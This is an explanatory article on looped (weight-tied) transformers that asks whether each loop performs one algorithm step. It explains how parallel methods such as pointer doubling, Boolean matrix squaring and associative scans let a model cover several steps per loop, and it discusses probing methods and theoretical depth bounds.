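# Looped transformers that take several algorithm steps per loop: parallel shortcuts and the measurement of reasoning depth

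## What is a looped transformer, and why expect one reasoning step per loop?

A looped transformer is a neural network that runs its data through the same block of layers several times before it gives an answer. An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, runs its data once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. Looping lets a model compute through many layers while storing the weights of only a few. It also lets an engineer choose the model's depth by setting the number of passes, which can be raised at test time for a harder problem. Researchers also call these models recurrent-depth or weight-tied transformers.

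*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design. It drew limited attention until developers scaled it to language models with billions of parameters, such as Ouro (up to 2.6 billion parameters, four loops) and Huginn (3.5 billion, 32 loops). *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later added a 20-billion-parameter model that loops twice.

Experiments from 2026, nearly all on small models and synthetic puzzles, show that trained looped transformers do not always carry out one reasoning step per loop. The idea that they do arose with the design, and it is attractive because it would let us count reasoning steps by counting loops. It has a reasonable basis, but its weakness is easier to see once the architecture is explained.

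### Inside one layer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or digits. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors at all positions together form the hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the state and adds its output back to it.

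A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position i it computes weights a(i,j) over the positions j, which sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold:

h_i ← h_i + Σ_j a(i,j) · V · h_j

Here V is a learned matrix that picks out what to copy. The weights depend on the contents of the vectors, so a position that holds "node 4" can draw on whichever position holds the edge leaving node 4, wherever in the text that edge happens to stand. In practice several such operations, called heads, run side by side in each layer. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately, using the same function at every position:

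h_i ← h_i + FF(h_i)

No information crosses between positions in this second operation. (Both formulas leave out some rescaling.)

Within a layer, all positions update at once, each using the state from before the update. A position can therefore fetch what another position already held, but not what that position is currently computing. If the target of one lookup depends on the result of an earlier lookup, the later one ordinarily has to wait for the next layer.

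### Feeding the output back

Write F for the whole block of layers and h(0) for the hidden state that represents the input. A looped transformer computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1,

and an output layer then converts h(T) into an answer. The weights inside F are the same every time. T is the loop budget.

Actual models vary this recipe slightly. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some of its models the original input e again in every loop, so the update becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t), e). *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned vector marking the loop number, so the shared block can behave somewhat differently from loop to loop. Other models put unrepeated layers around the block. In the notation of *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a model with s layers before the block, r layers in it and t layers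 after it has s + r·d + t layers in total when the block runs d times.

The 20-billion-parameter model of Gao and colleagues departs further by repeating each layer before moving to the next. A three-layer block looped twice would normally run its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but theirs would run them in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The data never pass through all the layers once and then return to the first, so the model's loop count does not mean the same thing as Huginn's.

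Looped and unlooped models are usually compared by effective depth, the number of layers in the block multiplied by the number of loops. Four layers run eight times make 32 layer evaluations, the same as 32 distinct layers run once. Sesodia and colleagues trained both of these models. The looped one had 3.22 million parameters and the unlooped one 25.72 million, yet both took about 329 minutes to train on the same hardware. Because looping reduces the number of weights but not the amount of computation, Gao and colleagues argue that Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and runs 32 loops, is fairly compared with an ordinary model of about 112 billion parameters.

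### Two tasks with known intermediate answers

To find out what each loop does, an experimenter needs to know the correct intermediate results. Ordinary text doesn't provide them, so the most relevant studies use puzzles in which the correct value at every intermediate step is known. Two of these puzzles recur throughout the subject.

One is to follow edges through a graph. Take six nodes and this list of edges, in shuffled order:

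6→3, 1→4, 5→1, 2→6, 3→5, 4→2

The task is to find the node reached by following H edges from a given start. Each move along an edge is a hop. With H = 4, the walk from node 1 goes to 4, 2, 6 and then 3, so the answer is 3. Because the list is shuffled, an edge's position in the text does not indicate when it will be used in the walk. The obvious method cannot look up the third edge until it has found the end of the second.

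Sesodia and colleagues use this task with 16 nodes arranged in a single cycle and between 1 and 15 hops. H hops forward around the cycle lead to the same node as 16 − H hops backward, so no question needs more than eight hops in a row. In the six-node example, two hops back from node 1 (to 5, then to 3) lead to the same node as four hops forward.

The other puzzle is to compute running products of group elements. A group, in mathematics, is a collection of operations that one can carry out one after another, where any two in succession amount to a third operation in the collection, and where every operation can be undone. The input is a sequence g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, and the model must give the combined result so far at every position:

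p_i = g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ … ∘ g_i

Coin flips are the simplest case. A coin starts heads up, and each input either turns it over (1) or leaves it (0). For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the coin shows tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads. Each output records whether the number of 1s so far is odd (tails) or even (heads), which is why the literature calls this version prefix parity.

Harder versions replace the coin with a set of objects to rearrange. Zhang and colleagues use, among others, the 24 ways of reordering four objects and the 120 ways of reordering five. Order now matters, because swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making those swaps in the opposite order. The final product still doesn't depend on how the reorderings are grouped, so one can combine g₃ with g₄ before knowing the product of g₁ and g₂.

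Researchers count the steps a loop takes in units of the obvious serial algorithm for each puzzle. One step is one hop for the graph and one multiplication, p_i = p_{i−1} ∘ g_i, for the running product. The count is always relative to a stated serial algorithm, since a different algorithm for the same puzzle would have different steps.

### Where the one-step-per-loop picture comes from

The expectation of one reasoning step per loop comes partly from the form of the equation. A program that follows edges repeats one instruction, "replace the current node by the next node", and a looped transformer repeats one function, "replace h by F(h)", so each loop seems to correspond to one step of the program. Weight sharing strengthens this expectation, because a block used in every loop would seem best suited to an operation that every stage of the algorithm needs.

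Some early evidence pointed the same way. Dehghani and colleagues trained a version of their model that could stop looping separately at each position, and tested it on short stories with questions (the bAbI dataset). Averaged over all positions, the model used 2.3 loops on tasks that need one supporting fact, 3.1 on tasks that need two and 3.8 on tasks that need three. They said the chain of updates could be viewed as multi-hop reasoning. But each extra fact added less than one loop on average, the spread on the three-fact tasks was 2.2 loops either way, and many positions stopped after one or two loops. The figures show that the model used more computation on harder questions, but not that each loop dealt with one fact.

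Looped models also do well on problems that have iterative solutions. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained models to add up lists of three-digit numbers. With 32 numbers to add, a single layer run once got 0.0 percent right. The same layer looped twelve times got 99.6 percent, and twelve distinct layers got 100.0 percent. Among language models with an effective depth of 24 layers, one that looped a block of twelve layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for one with 24 distinct layers, although the looped model was worse at predicting text in general. Results of this kind suggest that looping favours learning procedures over storing facts, but accuracy scores don't show what the procedure does in each loop.

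The strongest support for the picture comes from constructions, in which researchers set the weights by hand. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) construct a looped transformer that runs arbitrary programs. The input sequence contains the program, a region of memory and a scratchpad for temporary values. The programs use a single type of instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or less. This instruction type is enough to express any computation.

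A block of nine layers executes one such instruction. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of that work, describes the stages in a later essay, *Can You Train a Computer?*. The first layer fetches the current instruction, the second fetches the two numbers it refers to, the middle layers subtract and store the result, and the final layers work out which instruction comes next. The output then goes back in as input for the next loop. Each loop executes exactly one step of the program, so a longer program needs more loops but no more layers.

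Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, did the same for textbook graph algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for shortest paths. They gave the transformer extra attention heads with direct access to the graph. They define simulating an algorithm as reproducing each of its steps, so their definition requires the stepwise correspondence. They also note that most experimental work on neural networks for graph algorithms trains the network on one step of the target algorithm and then loops it, so there too a loop corresponds to a step by design.

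A language model often does better if it writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Producing that text is itself a loop, since the model generates one token, appends it to the input and runs again. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens of chain of thought, there is a looped transformer of similar size that reaches the same output in m loops without writing any intermediate text.

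In the proof, the looped model receives m blank tokens after its input as workspace. A counter tracks the current loop, and only one blank position may change in each loop. Attention passes the latest result to the next position, and the feed-forward part imitates the conversion of a vector into a token and back. Each loop fills the next blank, so T loops reproduce T steps of written reasoning.

### What the constructions leave open

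Each of these results shows that there exist weights with which a looped transformer takes one step per loop. They don't show that training finds those weights, or that one step is the most a loop can do. In the chain-of-thought construction, nearly every position stays unchanged in any given loop, only so that the model keeps pace with a slower procedure. Saunshi and colleagues note that a looped model could produce several "latent thoughts" per loop, and in the same paper they prove that a one-layer block can combine n group elements in about log₂ n loops.

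Giannou and colleagues thought it conceivable that real language models contain subroutines similar to those in their machine, but they urged caution because nobody trains language models in a way that resembles their construction. Later attempts to train the SUBLEQ machine support that caution. Papailiopoulos recounts that a student's first attempt failed within a few weeks. He eventually succeeded with the help of an AI coding agent. The resulting transformer has 4.9 million parameters and executed as many as 61 instructions in a row without error. But each training example paired the machine's state before one instruction with its state after, so the model was explicitly trained to take one step per loop.

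The models in the 2026 experiments were not taught this way. Sesodia and colleagues computed the training error only from the output after the last loop and did not use any intermediate node as a target. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to output the correct running product at every position, so each intermediate product was a target somewhere in the sequence. But the model only had to output these products after the last loop, and the training did not specify the order in which to compute them.

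In the six-node example, a model has four loops to make four hops from node 1, and it could reach the answer in several ways. It might make one hop per loop, as expected, reaching nodes 4, 2, 6 and 3 in turn. It might make two hops per loop, reach node 3 after the second loop, and hold that answer through the remaining loops. It might go backward from node 1 through node 5 to node 3. Or its intermediate state might not resemble any node until the last loop. Each of these ends at node 3, so a training signal based only on the answer scores them all the same.

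Weight sharing only partly restricts the algorithms a looped transformer can use. The block must apply the same function in every loop, but that function can depend on the state it receives, which can include a count of the remaining hops. The model needs something like this count anyway, because otherwise it would continue past the answer when it has more loops than hops. A block can also have room for more than one lookup. A four-layer block applies attention four times in succession, whereas the SUBLEQ machine uses all nine of its layers to execute one instruction. How many steps could fit into a loop depends on the number of layers in the block and how much computation each step needs.

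A model that makes one hop per loop cannot answer an eight-hop question in four loops. If a four-loop model does answer such a question, it must have made several hops in at least one loop (packing) or used a different algorithm.

Researchers have assumed that each loop performs one reasoning step, largely without testing it. Zhang and colleagues call this the implicit story that "loop t performs the t-th step", and observe that it has guided training recipes, rules for when to stop looping, and attempts to interpret these models. Sesodia and colleagues trace the assumption to Giannou and Saunshi, among others, and contrast it with the possibility that a looped model merely imitates a deeper transformer without loops, in which case intermediate results need not line up with loops. Correct answers are compatible with either view, so deciding between them requires examining the hidden state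 as the model loops.

### Three ways of reading the hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some quantity from a model's hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. For example, a researcher might collect the states after loop 2 for thousands of prompts and train a probe to predict the node two hops from the start. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the state contains that node in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. As a safeguard, Sesodia and colleagues train a second probe on shuffled labels and count a node as readable only where the real probe's accuracy is at least 50 percentage points higher.

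The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state, so it needs no extra classifier. In a looped model, this shows what answer the model would give if it stopped after loop t. Because the output layer was trained on final states, it can miss information stored in another form. A clear reading is therefore informative, but the model may have computed a result even when the lens doesn't show it.

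Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its state. The method overwrites some of the model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then measures the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If values copied from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" shift the answer to "Paris", those values carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

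The same operation works on loops. Suppose one run starts at node 1 of the six-node graph and another at node 4, both with four hops to make, so that their answers are 3 and 5. After loop 2, we copy the relevant part of the second run's state into the first and let the remaining loops finish. If the first run then answers 5, the copied state held the walk in progress and the later loops continued from it. A copy made after the final loop would only carry over the finished answer, which doesn't show how the model reached it.

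## How can each loop double the distance covered?

A walk of eight hops need not take eight loops. Place nine nodes in a row, joined by eight edges:

1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9

Suppose the input lists these edges in shuffled order, and the task is to find the node eight hops from node 1. A model that makes one hop per loop reaches node 2 in the first loop, node 3 in the second and node 9 in the eighth. Each loop uses only one edge, although all the edges are available from the start. A model could instead join 5→6 and 6→7 into a two-hop stretch before the walk reaches node 5.

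Parallel algorithms do this joining everywhere at once. The first round joins single edges into stretches of two, and the next joins those into stretches of four, so a path of n edges takes about log₂ n rounds. A path of a thousand edges takes ten rounds, and a path of a million takes twenty.

### Pointer doubling

The simplest version suits graphs in which every node has at most one way out. Each node v stores a pointer, next(v), which at first names the node one hop ahead. Node 9 has no outgoing edge, so it points to itself. Every round then applies one rule at all nine nodes simultaneously:

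next(v) ← next(next(v))

Each node replaces its pointer with a copy of the pointer stored at the node it points to. The pointers on the nine-node path change as follows.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (1 hop) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Round 1 (2 hops) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Round 2 (4 hops) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
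| Round 3 (8 hops) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In round 3, node 1 points to node 5 and node 5 points to node 9, so node 1's new pointer is node 9. This works because node 5's pointer also spans four hops by then, although no walk from node 1 has passed through node 5. The rule is the same at every distance, so it suits a block with shared weights.

If the number of hops H is not a power of two, the algorithm combines pointers of different lengths. Take H = 5, which is 101 in binary, or 4 + 1. The algorithm keeps a current position, initially node 1, and uses one binary digit per round, starting from the right:

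- Round 1: the digit is 1, so the position moves along node 1's one-hop pointer to node 2. Meanwhile all pointers double to two hops.
- Round 2: the digit is 0, so the position stays at node 2. The pointers double to four hops.
- Round 3: the digit is 1, so the position moves along node 2's four-hop pointer to node 6, which is five hops from node 1.

The walk takes three rounds instead of five, one for each binary digit of H. Each digit determines whether the position moves in that round, whereas a serial walker would count H down by one per loop. When H is a power of two, the start node's own pointer ends up holding the answer, which saves a round, so eight hops also take three rounds even though 8 has four binary digits.

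### Squaring the reachability matrix

If a node has several outgoing edges, one pointer cannot record every node a walk might reach. Instead, the algorithm usually stores a yes-or-no entry for every pair of nodes i and j, indicating whether any path leads from i to j.

Let A be the adjacency matrix, with A(i,j) = 1 if an edge runs from i to j and 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal, gives R = I + A, in which every node also reaches itself. Now square R in Boolean arithmetic, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition:

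R²(i,j) = 1 exactly when some node k has R(i,k) = 1 and R(k,j) = 1.

The node k is a midpoint, so R² marks every pair joined by a path of at most two edges. Squaring again raises the limit to four edges, and a third squaring raises it to eight. On the nine-node path, the first squaring marks the pair (1, 3) through node 2, the second marks (1, 5) through node 3, and the third marks (1, 9) through node 5. The number of marked pairs grows from 17 to 24, then 35, then 45, which is every pair with i ≤ j.

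The identity matrix is needed because A² alone marks only pairs of nodes connected by a walk of exactly two edges, so it can miss pairs connected by a single edge. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that ones on the diagonal let a walk stay at the same node for a step, so shorter paths are still included.

### The associative scan

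The same path can represent running products if each edge is labeled with a group element, g₁ to g₈. The running product p_i is then the combined effect of all edges from node 1 to node i + 1. The serial method takes seven multiplications in a row.

An associative scan starts with s_i = g_i at every position. In successive rounds, with d = 1, 2 and 4, it updates all positions beyond the d-th at once:

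s_i ← s_{i−d} ∘ s_i

After the first round, s_i covers the last two edges leading to i (or one, at the start of the path). After the second it covers four, and after the third it covers everything back to the beginning. Here is the coin from the parity puzzle, where 1 means a flip in the input row and an odd number of flips in the rows below.

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
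| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After d = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After d = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After d = 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row gives the correct state of the coin at every position, where 1 means tails. The method predates transformers, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* credits it to Hillis and Steele (1986) and Blelloch (1990).

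The scan works because multiplying the elements is associative, meaning that their grouping doesn't affect the product as long as the earlier segment stays on the left. Following pointers and multiplying Boolean matrices are also associative, so all three algorithms rely on this property. Joining two stretches must also produce a result no larger than either part, as when two pointers make one pointer and two matrices make one matrix of the same size. Not every multi-step problem has steps that combine this compactly.

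### How attention joins two stretches

In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value vector from its current state. The weight a(i,j) is large when the query at i matches the key at j, and position i then receives the values from the positions it matched.

For pointer doubling, the position for node v stores two names, v itself and a pointer, which is initially next(v). Attention uses the pointer as both query and value, and the node's own name as the key. After one round, position 1 holds pointer 3. Its query matches the key at position 3, which supplies the value 5, and the feed-forward part then replaces the 3 with 5. All nine positions update their pointers this way in the same layer, and the next loop repeats the process with longer pointers.

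Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, study a version of this task in which the pointers are implicit in a string of letters. Starting from the last letter, each hop goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter just after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the first hop goes from the final a to the previous a and lands on the b after it. The second goes from that b to the previous b and lands on c. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can make k such hops (the brackets mean rounding down), so eight hops take five layers. The hidden state can stay the same width as k grows, and each position draws only on earlier ones, as in ordinary language models.

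Attention can link any two positions, so position 1 can fetch from position 3 even though no edge joins nodes 1 and 3. Graph neural networks pass messages only along edges. Sanford and colleagues cite a theorem that such networks, unless their state is very wide, need depth that grows as a power of the graph's size, rather than its logarithm, to decide whether a part of the graph is connected.

Squaring a reachability matrix requires attention to gather information from many positions at once. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed Ouro, explain how a single layer can do this in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The token for node j stores j's name in one half of its vector and a list of the nodes j is known to reach in the other. The list is the query and the names are the keys, so attention spreads its weight over every node on j's list. The values are those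 nodes' lists, and the result is their union. After one loop on the nine-node path, node 1's list is {1, 2, 3} and node 3's list is {3, 4, 5}. The second loop extends node 1's list to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

Softmax, the function that turns match scores into weights, gives every position some positive weight, including nodes that are not on the list. The construction scales the scores to keep the weight on unlisted nodes small. With nine nodes, each listed node receives at least 1/9 of the weight, and all unlisted nodes together receive at most 1/36. A cutoff at 1/18 then sets each entry to exactly 1 or 0, which stops errors from accumulating over the loops.

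### Tripling the distance

An attention layer performs two matrix products, one to compute the match scores and another to mix the values. In the Ouro construction, the score product compares lists with names, which just recovers the lists, so only the mixing product extends paths. If the score product compares lists with lists instead, both products extend paths and the distance triples with each loop.

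Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, analyse a looped block of this kind:

H ← (H W Hᵀ) H V, with each row then rescaled to sum to one

H holds one row per node, and W and V are learned matrices. Suppose the graph's edges run both ways and each row starts with nonzero entries for the node itself and its neighbours. Nodes i and k then receive a positive score if their rows overlap, which happens when they are at most two edges apart. Mixing row k into row i extends the reach by one more edge. With suitable weights, each loop cubes H, so the distance covered is 3 edges after one loop and 9 after two. Two loops therefore span the nine-node path, and a block with two such layers would span it in one loop.

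This works only if edges go both ways. In a directed graph, two nodes with edges to the same third node would also match, even if neither could reach the other.

Ye and colleagues proved that each layer can at most triple the distance covered in a simplified attention-only transformer with nonnegative weights. With L layers, the model can decide which nodes are connected in any graph where connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart, but every choice of nonnegative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. The layers do not share weights, and the researchers found that the model learns this solution only when trained on suitable data.

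Even after covering the distance, a model may still be unable to read off the answer. The block that Yang and colleagues analyse starts with averages instead of yes-or-no entries. On the nine-node path, each inner node begins with weight 1/2 on itself and 1/4 on each neighbour. After two ideal tripling loops, the entry linking node 1 to node 9 is positive but only about 0.00008, compared with an eventual value of 1/9. With a decision threshold of one half, their deliberately cautious formula guarantees correct answers from the fifth loop on. The figure of two loops assumes that the model restores yes-or-no values as it goes, as the cutoff in the Ouro construction does.

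### Theorems on logarithmic depth

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal prove that one fixed set of weights can solve such problems for inputs of any size, given enough loops. They use a somewhat idealised model in which attention divides its weight equally among only the best-matching positions, numbers need a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and each layer can mask out parts of the hidden state.

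Their theorem on graphs concerns a transformer with 17 layers before the looped block, two layers in the block and one after it. When the block is looped log₂ n times, rounded up, the transformer decides whether a path leads from one given node to another in any graph of n nodes, directed or undirected. The input contains the n² entries of the adjacency matrix and n³ blank padding tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). In the block's first layer, the token for (i, k, j) fetches the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) and records whether both are 1. In the second layer, the token for (i, j) averages over its n triples and records a 1 if both entries were 1 for any of them.

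This is repeated squaring with a separate token for every possible midpoint. The nine-node path uses 81 matrix tokens and 729 padding tokens. The theorem gives four loops for this path because its formula uses the number of nodes (nine) rather than edges (eight), but the matrix is complete after three.

The theorem on running products is about regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol changes the machine's state in a fixed way, so recognising a string amounts to multiplying those changes together. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a block of eight layers, looped ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and followed by nine more layers, can do this for any string of length n. It needs no padding, and each position uses information only from earlier ones.

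The proof uses a binary tree instead of the scan above. With eight elements, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 each combine with their left neighbour in the first loop. In the second, positions 4 and 8 combine with the segments before them, and after the third, position 8 holds the whole product. When the length is not a power of two, a marker at the end of the string collects the leftover segments. The same weights must work in every loop, so much of the eight-layer block is used to recompute which positions are still active, which includes working out whether a count is odd or even. If the weights may differ from loop to loop, four layers per doubling are enough.

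An ordinary transformer can imitate a looped one by stacking copies of its block, so these results also apply to models of fixed depth. By Merrill and Sabharwal's figures, 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity on graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion. The padding grows much faster than the depth. A graph of 128 nodes needs about 2.1 million padding tokens, and one of 2.1 billion would need about 10²⁸, far more than any computer could store.

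The Ouro theorem puts the same information in the width of the model. Zhu and colleagues imagine that a model has learned some facts in training and finds others in its prompt, so that part of the graph lies in the weights and part in the input. They prove that a one-layer looped transformer with a single attention head and vectors of length 2n can answer every reachability question about the combined graph after

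1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops,

where D, which must be at least 1, is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes that are connected. The nine-node path has D = 8, so the formula gives four loops. The additional loop allows the feed-forward part to insert the edges stored in the weights. If all eight edges are in the prompt, three loops suffice.

Because the vectors have length 2n, a model built for nine nodes cannot represent a tenth. The proof also assumes that every token attends to every other, that a cutoff function replaces standard normalisation, and that the input is already a matrix. Ouro's language models meet none of these conditions. The theorem shows that one shared layer can, in principle, square a matrix, but Zhu and colleagues state that it does not by itself explain the models' performance.

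### Can fewer loops suffice?

Sanford and colleagues study the question using massively parallel computation, a standard model of large computing clusters. Many machines divide the input among themselves, and none has enough memory to hold all of it. In each round, every machine processes what it stores and then exchanges messages with the others, within the limits of its memory. An algorithm's running time is the number of rounds it takes.

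Transformers and clusters of machines that exchange messages in rounds can provably simulate each other. A transformer with R + 1 layers can run any R-round cluster algorithm, using attention to deliver the messages. A cluster can simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. Known cluster algorithms therefore translate into transformers that find the connected parts of an undirected graph with about log D layers, where D bounds the diameter of each part. The width only has to grow as an arbitrarily small power of the input length.

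The correspondence also gives a lower limit on depth if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true. According to this conjecture, a cluster needs at least on the order of log n rounds to tell a single cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes. Every small neighbourhood looks the same in both graphs, so they differ only over long distances. The conjecture would imply that transformers that are narrow compared with D need a depth at least proportional to log D to decide connectivity.

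*Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains why the conjecture remains unproved. Even proving unconditionally that some polynomial-time problem needs more than a constant number of rounds would separate the complexity classes P and NC¹, which is a very hard problem.

A looped transformer is a special case of the ordinary transformers in these theorems. The conjecture therefore implies that, for a narrow looped model whose block has a fixed number of layers, the number of loops must grow at least in proportion to log D. The analysis also lets the feed-forward parts compute any function. The lower limit therefore holds even for unrealistically powerful layers, but real layers may not be able to compute the functions used in the constructions.

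The lower bound applies only when the vectors are narrow enough. If a single vector could hold the entire input, one feed-forward step with unlimited computing power could finish the task. The Ouro construction uses vectors of length 2n, which are too wide for the bound to apply.

Directed graphs appear to require more resources. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) tightened the link between transformers and cluster computing, and sorted graph problems by the size of transformer they need. At logarithmic depth, a width that grows as an arbitrarily small power of the input length is enough for undirected connectivity. For shortest paths and directed reachability, their construction needs a width slightly above the square root of the input length. They left open whether a narrow model with padding tokens could solve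 these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal later constructed one that solves directed reachability with n³ padding tokens.

### The price in work and storage

Theorists distinguish the depth of a parallel computation from its work. *The Complexity of Distributed Minimum Weight Cycle Approximation* (2026) defines work as the total amount of computation and depth as the amount that remains sequential after everything else runs in parallel. Doubling reduces depth and usually increases work. The figures for the nine-node path are as follows.

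| Method | Loops | Stored between loops | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per loop | 8 | 1 current node | 8 lookups |
| Pointer doubling | 3 | 9 pointers | 27 lookups |
| Boolean squaring | 3 | 81 entries | 2,187 midpoint checks |
| Boolean tripling | 2 | 81 entries | 2,916 midpoint checks |

The counts include every node and every pair, even where nothing changes. Squaring checks nine possible midpoints for each of 81 pairs in every loop. Tripling uses one fewer loop but performs more checks overall, because each loop takes two matrix products.

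The difference in total work grows quickly with the length of the path. On a path of a thousand nodes, the serial walk makes 999 lookups, pointer doubling makes about 10,000, and squaring performs about ten billion checks. Zhu and colleagues warn that their logarithmic number of loops is not a bound on total work, because the work in each loop grows as n³.

*Parallel Reachability in Almost Linear Work and Square Root Depth* (2019) describes an intermediate trade-off between depth and total work for directed graphs. On a graph of a million nodes, square-root depth means on the order of a thousand sequential rounds, compared with twenty for squaring, but the total work grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph.

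With its extra lookups, pointer doubling finds the endpoint for every starting node, whereas the serial walk finds it for only one. Walking separately from each of the nine nodes to the end of the path would take 36 lookups, more than the 27 that doubling needs. But if the task is to find the endpoint for only one starting node, most of doubling's results go unused.

Pointer doubling performs more useful operations than making one hop per loop, but it would take a transformer less computation in total, because the block computes at every position in every loop whether or not the results are useful. A model that makes one hop per loop runs the whole block eight times and makes progress at only one position each time. With pointer doubling, the same block would run three times and use all nine positions. Pointer doubling also needs slightly more storage, since each position has to hold one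 more name. For reachability between all pairs, the model needs room for n² entries, either in wider vectors, as in the Ouro construction, or in additional tokens, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, describe a computation as a graph of elementary operations, with arrows showing which results each operation needs. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it. A looped transformer can carry out the computation in a number of loops proportional to the depth, while a chain of thought takes a number of steps proportional to the size. The result for loops assumes that each operation uses only a few earlier results and that the intermediate values fit into memory proportional to the input length.

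For running products over the eight edges, the serial method has a size of seven multiplications and a depth of seven. The scan has a depth of three but a size of 17, because its rounds perform seven, six and four multiplications. If only the final product is needed, the binary tree finishes in three rounds with seven multiplications, as few as the serial method. The scan uses ten more multiplications than the tree to get the correct product at every position, which the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also have to output.

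## Which multi-step problems can be shortened, and which cannot?

To double the number of steps it covers with each loop, a model has to combine steps before computing the state they act on. Suppose a problem asks for the result of applying the functions f₁, f₂, …, f_n in turn to a starting state x. A serial method stores one state at a time, first f₁(x), then f₂(f₁(x)), and so on. A parallel method combines f₇ and f₈ before it has their input, so it must store the functions themselves. It composes neighbouring functions until only one remains, then applies that function to x.

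As in the scan, how the steps are grouped doesn't affect the result. But the joined function must take up no more space than a single step and take no longer to apply. If each joining doubles the function's size, the growth cancels the saving in rounds.

### Steps that combine compactly

Sesodia and colleagues use a cycle of 16 nodes. A list that names the next node for each of the 16 describes one hop completely. Each name takes 4 bits, so the list takes 64. A list of the same size can describe two hops or a thousand, by naming the node reached from each starting node. Following the cycle one hop at a time from a single starting node requires storing only the current node's name. The list is 16 times as large because it covers every possible starting node.

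The cycle is a permutation, meaning that no two nodes lead to the same place, but the method doesn't need this. For example, a lamp might have three buttons, labelled on, off and switch. Any sequence of presses, however long, has one of four effects: it turns the lamp on, turns it off, reverses it or leaves it as it was. We can work out that the sequence switch, switch, off, switch leaves the lamp on without knowing whether it was on at the start.

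The lamp is a small finite automaton, the kind of machine that recognises regular languages. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on an input of T symbols with depth proportional to log T. The construction stores maps from states to states instead of the current state. The attention layers need width proportional to the number of states, and the feed-forward layers need width proportional to the square of that number.

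A model could also take several steps at once by memorising the outcome of every possible run of symbols, but there are quickly too many runs to memorise. Suppose each of ten layers handles ten symbols of a 100-symbol input. Each layer has to distinguish 1,024 runs if there are two possible symbols, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if there are 60.

### Steps that grow when combined

Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries defines the rule. If the row has 256 cells and its ends are joined, each update turns one 256-bit number into another.

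Joining updates makes the table grow. A cell's value two updates later depends on five cells, so the table needs 32 entries. Four updates take 512 entries, eight take 131,072 and sixteen take about 8.6 billion. After 128 updates a cell can depend on the whole row, so the table would need 2²⁵⁶ entries, or about 10⁷⁷. One could instead record two updates as "apply the rule twice". That description is short, but carrying it out takes as long as two updates.

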